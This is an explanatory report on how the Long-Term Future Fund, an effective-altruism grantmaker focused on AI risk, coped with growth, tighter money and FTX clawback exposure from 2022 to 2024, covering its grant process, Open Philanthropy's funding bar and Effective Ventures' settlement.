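# The Long-Term Future Fund after the FTX collapse, November 2022 to 2023

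## The fund, its backers and the end of the FTX Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a small grantmaker that pays individuals and small projects to work on reducing catastrophic risks, mainly those from advanced artificial intelligence. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its supporters are mostly longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the main donor to the FTX Future Fund, a much larger longtermist grantmaker. The Future Fund's staff resigned that week and warned that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. Over the following year the LTFF had more applicants and less money, and the charities that housed it faced possibly having to return FTX money.

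The LTFF is one of four funds inside EA Funds, an organisation that collects donations and passes them on as grants. The other three cover global health, animal welfare and the "infrastructure" of effective altruism, such as local groups and podcasts. Much of the public record about the LTFF consists of posts by its staff on the Effective Altruism Forum, often under usernames. In *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh (posting as Linch and calebp, 2023) described the fund's purpose as reducing catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, and building a community of people who work on such problems.

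### How the fund worked

A typical grant covered one person's living costs for some months or got a small project started. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants that the fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging about $37,000. One of the largest, $316,000, went to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs newcomers to AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) with established researchers. A $200,000 grant supported three engineers for four months while they built Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Daniel Filan received $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of his podcast, in which he interviews AI safety researchers.

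Many of these grants were based on confidence in the applicants. Zhang, who evaluated the Manifold application, noted at the time that the quality of the three engineers and their cohesion as a team were enough to decide it, and the case for play-money prediction markets was not a factor.

About five fund managers made such judgements at any one time, alongside other jobs. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023), Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from February 2021, wrote that managers usually committed three to ten hours a week. Zhang worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Oliver Habryka ran the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. EA Funds offered managers $60 an hour, though many volunteered. Parikh was the only full-time employee across all four funds.

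Zhang and Parikh defended the part-time model, arguing that people who work directly on a problem are better judges of proposals, especially in a field where grantmakers rarely find out whether they chose well. Bergal was less sure. Part-timers had no manager making sure they worked their hours, and most applications were reviewed thoroughly by only one person, then checked by the chair. As the number of applications grew, Bergal wrote, the fund went from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

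EA Funds was a fiscally sponsored project of Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, so a donation to the LTFF was legally a donation to EV UK or EV US. EV's operations team paid out the grants and handled the legal work, and its charges made up 60 to 80% of EA Funds' running costs. EV also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main community-building organisation. Because the LTFF shared a legal host with other projects, FTX's failure could affect it through EV, whether or not the fund itself had received FTX money. Rebecca Kagan, an LTFF manager who sat on EV's board, left the fund because the board's work after the collapse took up too much of her time.

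### Growth and the always-open form

When Bergal joined the LTFF as a fund manager in June 2020, it ran three application rounds a year, with roughly 50 applications in each. The first three rows below give Bergal's figures for the change since then, and the last two rows are derived from them.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
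| Total value | about $1.3M | about $9.1M |
| Grants per 100 applications | 16 | 30 |
| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

Grants stayed about the same size while their number rose almost eightfold. The fund approved about twice the share of applications, even though four times as many people applied. The later period includes roughly eight months before the FTX collapse and four after, so these figures don't reflect only the boom. But much of the rise came earlier, since monthly applications in 2022 already averaged about twice their level in late 2021.

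The largest change to the process came in June 2021. Until then, unless the fund agreed to treat a case as urgent, applicants had to meet fixed deadlines, which EA Funds had set for 7 March, 13 June and 3 October that year, with decisions about four weeks after each. Jonas_ (2021) announced in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* that people could apply on any day. The fund aimed to evaluate most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42. It would consider requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and occasionally more, for purposes including student scholarships and buying academics out of their teaching.

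Bergal, who credited the idea of rolling applications to Ozzie Gooen, guessed that it had been "a pretty big boost" to the fund's impact because it brought in projects that other funders never saw. Josh Jacobson, a commenter on the announcement, offered some anecdotal support, saying he knew of people who had moved on to less valuable work because no round was open when they needed one. The change also made the managers' job harder, because they had been able to plan around three busy periods a year and now had to track a separate deadline for every applicant.

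Rolling applications cannot explain all of the growth, however. The Long-Term Future Fund (2021) had already reported 129 applications in a single round that spring, before the switch.

Bergal also stopped requiring grantees to accept a public write-up, again in the hope of attracting better applications. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended went to grants it did not report publicly.

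### Who paid for it

Individual donors could not keep up with this expansion, so in the second half of 2021 the fund applied to larger institutions. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022) reports that at the end of that year the fund received grants of $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another longtermist grantmaker. Bergal expected to rely mainly on such funders from then on.

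Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the field's largest funder. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $7,783,000 in February 2022 for the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund to share over two years.

In the fund's own documents, Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's 2022 funding at about 45%, while Zhang and Parikh put it at 40%. Neither document explains the difference, which is probably small in dollars. Zhang and Parikh report total donations of $7.4 million for 2022, and if that includes Open Philanthropy's money, the difference is less than $400,000.

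They also note that the $7.4 million was less than the fund paid out that year, though how much less is unclear. They put the LTFF's 2022 payments at $12 million, but Bergal and colleagues report almost the same sum, $12.16 million, for the sixteen months to April 2023. Parikh elsewhere estimates about $10 million, which looks more plausible. On either figure, the LTFF spent much more than it took in during 2022.

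Money was only one of the ties to Open Philanthropy. EA Funds set out the others in an update in the summer of 2023, when the two organisations had decided to separate:

- Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming the LTFF's chair, and held both positions from then on.
- Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, joined the same Open Philanthropy team in November 2022.
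- Claire Zabel, who supervised them both at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of EV UK and met Parikh regularly to advise on EA Funds.
- Open Philanthropy had covered EA Funds' entire operating budget over the previous year.

Bergal and Daniel worked for the funds as volunteers. Even so, an applicant Open Philanthropy had turned down could reasonably wonder how independent a second opinion from the LTFF would be.

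### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund could also seek grants from the FTX Future Fund (2022), which launched at the end of February. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and, in principle, up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the money, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead ran the fund with a team that included the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism.

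The team wanted to test ways of giving money away quickly. An open call in March drew more than 1,700 applications, and they funded 69. They were more enthusiastic about regranting, which meant giving budgets to independent part-time grantmakers who might know of people the staff didn't. The FTX Future Fund (2022) began with 21 of these regrantors and paid them according to the quality and volume of their grants. A regrantor found a project, dealt with the recipient and recommended a sum. The staff checked the recommendation, mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. By June the programme had more than 100 regrantors and over $100 million set aside for a six-month trial, though more than half of them had yet to make a grant.

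Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the first four months:

| Route | Grants and investments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M |
| Open call | 69 | about $26M |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | about $73M |

AI accounted for 76 of the grants and about $20 million, more than twice what the LTFF gave to all causes in a year. Most of the money went out in large grants, but 119 grants were for less than $50,000 and together came to about $2 million. These smaller grants went to much the same sort of people as the LTFF's: students, career-changers and independent researchers. Some recipients got money from both funders. Manifold Markets, for example, got $200,000 from the LTFF and then $1 million through a regrantor.

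*Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that, by the Future Fund's own count, it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022. That total counted commitments, and recipients received less, though how much less is unknown. A New York Times article reprinted by the Khaleej Times gave an October figure of $90 million through the Future Fund, but the reporters could not tell how much of that was still to be paid in instalments. No endowment backed these commitments. Bankman-Fried told the newspaper that month that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", because too little of his wealth was in cash.

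### The collapse

FTX failed within days in early November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him in November 2023.

The Future Fund's team, Beckstead, MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit and Ketan Ramakrishnan, resigned together on Thursday 10 November, before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Kahn and the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023) date the resignation to Friday, but by eight o'clock that morning Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, had reported that the team resigned on Thursday.

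In their public statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had supplied the money. They thought there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They offered to try to answer questions by email as private individuals, since they no longer worked there. They wrote nothing about money that grantees had already received, including whether it was safe to spend.

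EV had close ties to the Future Fund. The second-largest grant on the Future Fund's website, $13.9 million, had gone to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The New York Times reported that MacAskill chaired the Centre's British board and Beckstead its American one.

### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2023

- **10 November 2022:** The FTX Future Fund's team resigns.
- **11 November 2022:** FTX files for bankruptcy.
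- **End of 2022:** The LTFF raises its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will approve a grant.
- **March to May 2023:** The LTFF spends about $1 million a month.
- **3 July 2023:** Its reserves stand at $992,870, or about one month's spending.
- **Summer 2023:** Open Philanthropy replaces its fixed grants with donation matching. For six months it will add $2 for every $1 that others give, up to $3.5 million for the LTFF.
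- **2 August 2023:** Bergal announces plans to step down as chair.
- **29 August 2023:** Zhang and Parikh publish an appeal for $2.7 million for the LTFF.
- **13 September 2023:** Donations and firm promises reach about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching.
- **December 2023:** The LTFF's grantmakers launch the ARM Fund, for donors who want to support only work on catastrophic risks from AI.
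- **21 December 2023:** EA Funds reports that donors have used up the LTFF's full $3.5 million match.

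## Choosing whom to fund with more applicants and less money

### Displaced grantees

The end of the Future Fund left many people with work under way and no money to continue it. Open Philanthropy opened an application form for these displaced grantees in mid-November 2022, within about a week of the Future Fund team's resignation. The announcement, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, covered work on AI risk, biosecurity and longtermist community-building, and invited applications from:

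- grantees who had never received some or all of the money the Future Fund had promised them
- grantees who had received money but wanted to set it aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors
- anyone whose funding the collapse had disrupted in another way, such as a person expecting a grant from an organisation that the Future Fund had promised to support.

Staff added in the comments that people who could continue for some months without new funding were also welcome to apply. The form was short, and one applicant reported that it required the old Future Fund application but no new writing.

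Open Philanthropy judged applicants as it did in its other longtermist programmes, by whether the grant was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. A promise from the Future Fund did not entitle them to funding. Open Philanthropy said it would give some weight to "stability and continuity", but warned that its funding bar was about to rise and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. It aimed to answer within each applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the case wasn't urgent. About five months later, a commenter asked how many grants the programme had made and got no public answer.

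The LTFF doesn't seem to have offered anything similar. In December 2022 Parikh wrote that EA Funds was still assessing applications and paying grants, though more slowly than usual, and pointed people affected by the collapse to Open Philanthropy's form. Displaced grantees could also apply through the LTFF's ordinary form, but the fund didn't publish how many applied or how many it funded. None of the grant descriptions that Bergal and colleagues published mentions replacing FTX money. The closest is an $11,560 grant from February 2023 that included "bridge funding" to finish a report on AI governance. Most of the descriptions are a line long, and 52 grantees opted out of public reporting, so the LTFF may well have replaced some grantees' lost FTX funding without the published records showing it.

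If so, the fund probably rescued few of them in the first weeks. It approved 19 publicly reported grants in November 2022, 3 in December, 13 in January, 17 in February and 29 in March, according to the decision dates that Bergal and colleagues list. EV's legal troubles probably explain much of the drop in December.

### How much of the growth came after FTX

The LTFF averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The 2022 average includes the last seven weeks of the year, after FTX failed. Even if applications had already reached 90 a month in November and December, the average for the first ten months would have been about 65, so more than half of the rise from 35 to 90 would have come before the collapse.

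Habryka later gave a much larger figure, writing in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) that the fund's "grant volume" had grown about fivefold over the past one to two years, especially in the last eight months. If he meant applications, the published averages show growth of about 2.6 times from late 2021 to early 2023. Applications grew fivefold only when measured from 2020, when the fund received fewer than 18 a month. If he meant grants, the increase since 2020 was more than fivefold, but that period is also longer than the one he gave.

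Many participants in the SERI MATS programme applied at about the same time in the summer of 2023, which could explain part of the gap. But five times the late-2021 rate would be 175 applications a month, nearly double the highest average the fund reported. Habryka gave his figure in a quick reply in a comment thread, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

The fund's acceptance rates don't show how much harder it became to get a grant. Bergal and colleagues give only one pair of rates for January 2022 to April 2023, and ten of those sixteen months came before the collapse. Over the whole period, the LTFF recommended $13.0 million in grants and accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50.0% excluding "desk rejections" (applications that managers turned down at first look). The two rates imply that managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications.

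### Raising the bar

Zhang wrote in the question session that in 2021 and 2022 the LTFF was trying "to some degree" to share one funding bar with other longtermist funders, which in practice meant pegging its bar to Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy's decisions that winter therefore mattered even to LTFF applicants who had never approached it.

Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained why it had to be choosier. With FTX gone, more projects were competing for Open Philanthropy's money. The price of Meta shares had fallen, and the number of people doing longtermist work was growing. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, called the pause a soft one, because staff continued to make urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear any new bar, especially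 small ones. It ended around the turn of the year, once staff had worked out roughly where the new bar should be. They did this in three steps:

1. Team leaders ranked nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. Of any two grants, the one they would choose if they could make only one ranked higher. They sometimes split a large grant, so that its first $1 million could rank well above its second. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders.
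2. Staff estimated how much they could spend each year if they wanted the money to last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that longtermist work would get 30–50% of all the funding available to Open Philanthropy. At a 5% annual return after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital every year uses it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% uses it up in 50.
3. They divided the ranked list into tiers and added up the cost from the top. They settled on funding everything in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants would get money only under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate.

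About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy granted over those 18 months would have qualified at tier 4 or better, and about 70% at tier 5 or better. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed the new bar.

The result was mainly a budget rule. Karnofsky thought the ideal method would be to estimate the value per dollar of every grant, including future ones, and reject any worse than the least valuable grant Open Philanthropy would otherwise ever make. But none of the several attempts he had seen produced recommendations he trusted more than informal judgement. The rule was also stricter than it needed to be to make the money last 20 years. Open Philanthropy could roughly double its spending and still have enough for that long, which left room for the growth in good applications that Karnofsky expected.

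Outsiders could not easily tell how high the new bar was, because staff defined it by comparison with particular grants they knew well. A commenter called weeatquince, who was involved with the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers and argued that uncertainty about the bar discouraged people from founding new longtermist organisations. Another commenter, Aleks_K, replied that readers would mistake a judgement of one grant for a judgement of the whole organisation. Habryka and a few other heads of organisations said they would be happy for their own tiers to be published.

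The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues applied the new bar to the original numerical ratings of grants the fund had made earlier that year, and calculated that it would have excluded 28% of them. This assumes that a given rating meant the same thing before and after the collapse. It may not have, because the fund had a high turnover of managers and usually only one of them examined an application thoroughly. If managers rated more harshly once money was short, the true figure would be higher than 28%.

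This 28% appears to count grants, while the roughly 45% of past spending that fell below Open Philanthropy's new bar counts dollars over a different period, so the two figures can't show whether the LTFF's bar still matched Open Philanthropy's. Zhang thought the two bars had become quite different by the summer of 2023, when the LTFF was so short of cash that it put some good applications on hold. By then, he wrote, the weakest grants it was still making were noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's weakest.

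Applicants whom the LTFF turned down could not count on Open Philanthropy to fund them instead. Bergal estimated that only around 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied there. Open Philanthropy had no open application process for technical AI safety research at the time, and only one person working full-time on grants in that area.

### Second thoughts about grants and pay

The shortage of money changed how Zhang assessed the Manifold Markets grant. In March 2022 he thought the three engineers were well worth $200,000. In June 2023 he added to his notes that he had "grown more confused" about the grant's value, although Manifold had done as well as he had hoped, or somewhat better. He explained that technology start-ups' valuations had fallen since he recommended the grant, and that because effective altruism had so much less money, $200,000 was "arguably much more costly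 now than a year ago". He was still broadly glad to have Manifold around.

FTX's failure also changed what managers looked for. Zhang had recommended $71,000 for Solomon Sia to study US regulation of prediction markets, and later said that a link to effective altruism had probably gone from a mild advantage in such work to a moderate liability. Sia and a collaborator still thought it was an advantage. Habryka supported $22,000 for meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, partly because the collapse had made him more eager to have several different communities working on the problems he cared about.

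The size of stipends was harder to settle. According to Parikh, the manager usually estimated what an applicant could earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live, and took 70% of that as a benchmark. For someone who could earn $200,000, the benchmark would be $140,000. If the request was close to the benchmark, the manager approved it unchanged. Otherwise the manager might adjust it, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

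Habryka, who also used this rule, wanted a stipend high enough that talented people would not take industry jobs instead, but low enough to put off those attracted by easy money and light supervision. He also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Parikh argued that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that a grant offers less security than a job.

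Habryka explained his doubts about the rule in his notes on a $220,000 grant for a year of research by Alexander Turner, an AI alignment researcher. The grant was about six times the fund's average. Since FTX failed, Habryka wrote, an "enormous number of good projects" could no longer afford to pay people at their previous rates. He suggested that perhaps the field should accept much lower stipends, and lose some talented people, so that it could better withstand the next funding shock. But growing public concern about AI might bring in new donors, or it might bring in more researchers, whose competition could push pay down anyway.

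He was undecided, and the fund doesn't appear to have changed its policy. Parikh still described the 70% benchmark as common practice in mid-2023. Managers also disagreed about applying it to doctoral students, whose normal university stipends are far below 70% of an industry salary. Zhang said in the question session that paying the benchmark would break with academic custom and cost the fund more, but that paying the customary rate would leave students worse off than other grantees whose work might be less valuable.

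### Slower decisions

In an August 2023 post, Bergal apologised to applicants because the fund had become "significantly less reliable and consistent", especially since FTX collapsed. Applications had increased, and having less money made each decision harder and more important. At least one manager was also "overwhelmingly busy" with the aftermath of FTX. This was presumably Kagan, given her work on EV's board.

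Daniel Eth, a guest manager, noticed that colleagues deliberated longer over borderline cases, because a higher bar meant choosing between better applications. According to one answer in the question session hosted by Zhang (2023), two or three people usually rated each application, with more rating large grants and those close to the bar.

Much of the delay came from combining part-time managers with rolling deadlines. Bergal, who also had a second job, assigned the applications, tracked the deadlines and checked most decisions. Hiring more managers didn't reliably help, because when she was unsure of a new manager's judgement, she felt she had to read the full application herself, which made the queue longer.

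The fund reported that applicants waited a median of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023, and a mean of 54 days across the fund's whole history. The gap suggests that some applicants waited much longer than most, although the figures cover different periods. Bergal confirmed that a small number had waited a very long time. She also described a slowdown after the collapse, but neither figure isolates those months, so the evidence for it is her account rather than a published measurement.

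In September 2023 the fund still promised on its website to answer applicants within eight weeks, and typically within four. Ryan Carey, a commenter in the question session, called the fund's malfunctioning "severe". He said the average response time of about two months presumably included many easy decisions, and he understood that some applicants had to send several emails and wait weeks more after the deadline. He accepted that the field needed an alternative to Open Philanthropy, but part of him thought donors should look elsewhere for one if the LTFF couldn't "get it together on a basic level".

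The managers disagreed about whether he was right:

- Zhang called the criticism "very fair" and said that he would try to correct the website. He told donors who cared about speed that Manifund, a newer grantmaker, was probably faster.
- Parikh thought it unfair. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and other longtermist funders, and he doubted that Carey could know the LTFF was slower than they were. It had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months with mostly part-time staff.
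- Habryka blamed the increase in volume and thought the basics would otherwise have been fine. Carey conceded that a temporary fivefold increase could be very disruptive. Another commenter objected that a period of eight months to two years was long enough for the fund to have adapted.
- Bergal agreed that the outdated promise was "real bad". If the fund could not hire full-time staff within a few months, and a full-time chair in particular, she thought it should go back to fixed rounds.

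Parikh may well have been right about other funders. Abraham Rowe, a commenter with long experience of nonprofit fundraising, guessed that 80% of institutional funders took longer than two months. But this doesn't answer Carey's complaint that the fund was missing its own deadlines, and even Parikh agreed it should give applicants more accurate expectations. Better software was unlikely to be enough, since the fund already had automatic reminders. Zhang thought that once managers had missed one deadline, they found it easier to ignore the next.

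### Funding through personal networks

Kagan thought the shortage of time also affected who got money. In a comment on abergal's post, she wrote that managers relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so applicants they already knew of were "much more likely to be funded". The fund found it easy to support effective altruists and members of the rationality community (the overlapping movement around LessWrong), but often missed promising people outside those groups. It also tended to favour individuals over ambitious new organisations, which take longer to assess, and sometimes relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion.

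The fund published no acceptance rates for insiders and outsiders, so the size of the effect is unknown. But some of its notes fit her description. When Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research on AI alignment, he wrote that he had engaged relatively little with the work. He relied mainly on positive references and Kosoy's contributions to online discussions. That may be a sensible way to judge very technical research, but it favors people whose referees the managers already trust.

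Bergal was pushing the fund to reduce delays by prioritizing applications that looked particularly promising at a quick glance, but Kagan's point complicates this remedy, because a familiar name or referee is one of the easiest things to spot quickly. Kagan preferred to hire full-time managers, even if they had less expertise, and give them more training and support. Parikh was open to creating junior positions, but the fund had tried them with "mixed success", and Bergal was confident that a lower standard for managers would lead to worse grants.

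Kagan's doubts also kept her from returning to the fund. She had become sceptical, especially after FTX, of a system that moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision".

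## Dealing with FTX money that might have to be returned

People whom the Future Fund had already paid might have to return the money, because FTX's creditors might have a claim to it. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate (the assets it has left, and the managers and lawyers who look after them for creditors) can sometimes recover, or "claw back", payments the company made before it failed, even from people who did nothing wrong.

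### What the estate could claim

Within days of FTX's bankruptcy filing, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, posting as Molly, explained the rules to worried grantees in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The estate had two main ways to recover a payment:

- A preference claim covers the 90 days before the filing, which in this case meant payments since about mid-August 2022. It exists to stop a failing company from paying favoured creditors ahead of the rest.
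- A fraudulent conveyance claim reaches back two years. The estate can argue that the company moved money out to keep it from creditors. Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, it can also argue that the company was insolvent and got too little in return, whatever its motive. Either way, the recipient need not have known of any fraud.

An estate can also use state laws, which often reach back about four years.

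Molly wrote that the estate would "probably ask" for all or part of any money paid in the last 90 days. One commenter had spoken to lawyers who apparently thought preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Both could be right because, as another commenter pointed out, a demand letter costs little to send, so the estate's lawyers might send one even if they doubted they would win. A preference claim has to concern a payment towards an existing debt. A grant doesn't fit that description well, although a signed grant agreement might create such a debt.

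Good faith protects recipients against a fraudulent conveyance claim only to the extent that they gave the company something of value in return, and most grantees had given FTX nothing it could sell. Commenters on Molly's post argued over a similar defence to preference claims. One doubted that charitable work would count, since it did nothing to restore FTX's finances. Another suggested, cynically, that grants had improved FTX's reputation. The Bankruptcy Code does protect some charitable gifts, but only those made by individuals, and the Future Fund's money seems to have come from companies that were now bankrupt.

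Grantees who had been promised money in a binding agreement but never received it might be creditors themselves. In November 2022, Molly thought it was unclear whether any money would be left for them. By early 2024, the estate's lawyers expected to pay in full the customers and other unsecured creditors whose claims the court accepted.

### Spending, setting aside or returning the money

Suppose a researcher received $40,000 from the Future Fund in May 2022 for a year's work and had spent half of it by November. In this invented case, the researcher could have needed the following from another funder:

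| Choice | Needed at once | Possible later bill |
|---|---|---|
| Keep spending | Nothing | Up to $40,000 |
| Set the rest aside | $20,000 to finish the work | Up to $20,000 for the part already spent |
| Return the rest | $20,000 to finish the work | Up to $20,000, or nothing with a full release from the estate |

A researcher who kept spending their FTX grant would not have to ask anyone for money straight away, but might have to ask for more later. The other choices meant applying immediately to the LTFF or to Open Philanthropy, whose form covered people setting money aside. The new grant would pay only for work that the FTX grant had been meant to cover.

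Early advice favoured waiting, and *Clawbacks probably don't spend FTX grantee money* recommended making no irreversible decisions until the facts were clearer. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* summarises a 12 November post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as mainly about money that grantees had "spent" in the sense that they had already provided the services it paid for. He urged these grantees not to harm themselves by giving it back. The two positions are compatible, because money already earned raises different questions from money meant for future work.

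Reuters, as summarised by ABI, reported that some researchers were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. FTX soon announced a process for voluntary returns, but *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned grantees to get a proper release of claims in exchange, because without one they could return the money and still face a second demand.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers, returned its FTX funds through a settlement. It shared the outcome on the Effective Altruism Forum because many readers might face similar claims. One commenter thought BERI's decision was good both ethically and strategically.

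The charity evaluator GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity and sent it to its recommended charities in May 2022. Although GiveWell had already given the money away, the FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the other charity each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which protected the charities it had supported from clawbacks.

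Organisations returning FTX funds might qualify as creditors and get paid back, according to the title of a 2024 post listed on the Forum's *FTX collapse* topic page.

### How the estate treated small grants

In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX. The estate's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell gave the examiner a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. They had pursued the largest donations first, then the next largest, and then worked with a second law firm on smaller ones. They concluded that recovering the smallest would probably cost more than it brought in.

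According to the examiner's report, published that May, more than 50 nonprofits had so far returned a total of about $70 million, all without litigation. If that includes the $26.8 million from EV, the others returned less than $900,000 each on average.

Individual grantees still found it hard to know what to expect. Open Philanthropy's legal team knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and it wasn't clear which donations the lawyers counted as the "smallest".

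Most of the remaining risk ended in November 2024, when the two-year deadline for suing grantees passed. In *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*, Molly wrote in January 2025 that recipients should be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that local law might allow claims for six years, but doubted that the estate would hire lawyers there over a small grant.

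Another commenter still had the money from a small Future Fund grant meant for longtermist work. Once the deadline had passed, they donated all of it to GiveWell's top charities fund, which supports global health programs, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty.

### FTX money at EV and the LTFF

Because donations to the LTFF legally went to EV, the FTX estate could make a claim against EV but not against the fund. The fund could still lose money if EV had to give up FTX donations earmarked for the fund or use other donors' gifts to settle a claim. The LTFF's grantees could face claims only if FTX had also paid them directly or the LTFF had passed FTX money on to them.

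EV's published accounts do not show whether any FTX money reached the LTFF. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) covers only the British charity and reports EA Funds' grantmaking money as a single sum, which was £4,968,348 on 30 June 2023.

According to a comment based on a court filing about EV US's settlement, FTX had earmarked about $750,000 for the LTFF. The comment, posted in a thread that Habryka started about the filing, is the best evidence for this figure. The sum is about a tenth of the donations the fund reported for 2022 and about three-quarters of its reserves in July 2023. It is unclear from the comment whether the LTFF had spent the money before the collapse, or whether those reserves included any of it.

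### EV's settlement

In December 2023 EV announced that its two charities had settled with the estate for $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, later gave a figure of $4,246,503.16. When Habryka asked about the gap, another commenter confirmed his guess that the Commission had looked only at EV UK. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) supports this explanation. It reported that FTX had asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement of more than $22.5 million, which matches the $22.54 million left for EV US after subtracting EV UK's payment from the total.

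(EV UK's accounts put its FTX donations over two financial years at about £4.25 million. This is almost the same number as its settlement in dollars, so the accounts may have the wrong currency sign.)

EV US kept about $2.7 million it had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter in Habryka's thread thought EV US had much better defences for the 2018 money, because FTX's companies had paid it more than four years before the bankruptcy and may not have been insolvent at the time. The commenter thought EV US most likely had no workable defence for the 2022 money, though it might also have settled to avoid bad publicity.

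EV assured donors that it would not use new donations for the settlement. It said that all the money had come either from FTX or from a donor who knew about and supported this use. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy, but EV did not confirm it. If EV's account is right, the LTFF's other donors did not pay for the settlement. Full repayment should also have protected any LTFF grantees who had received FTX money through EV, since under US law an estate can recover the same payment only once.

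Other parts of EV did have to cover shortfalls. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, had received its FTX money through EV US but spent some of it through EV UK. When EV US froze the remaining money, EV UK had a deficit of £1,403,659, which it covered from unrestricted funds. It covered another £137,524 for Project Solve, a youth programme that closed after losing FTX, its only funder.

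### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK reported the collapse to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later. Two of EV UK's trustees had links to FTX, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the remaining trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". They kept £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money separate, and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency to deal with funds that might be the proceeds of crime.

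The Commission was more critical of how EV UK had operated before the collapse. Until October 2022 the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and it gave trustees and staff no formal training on the subject. As its income grew, it did not follow its own financial policies or review them regularly, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests, but it was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees with FTX links were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. Both resigned during the inquiry.

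Effective Ventures Foundation (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That reasonably describes the Commission's conclusions about the FTX money, but it is a generous summary of the findings on conflicts and financial controls.

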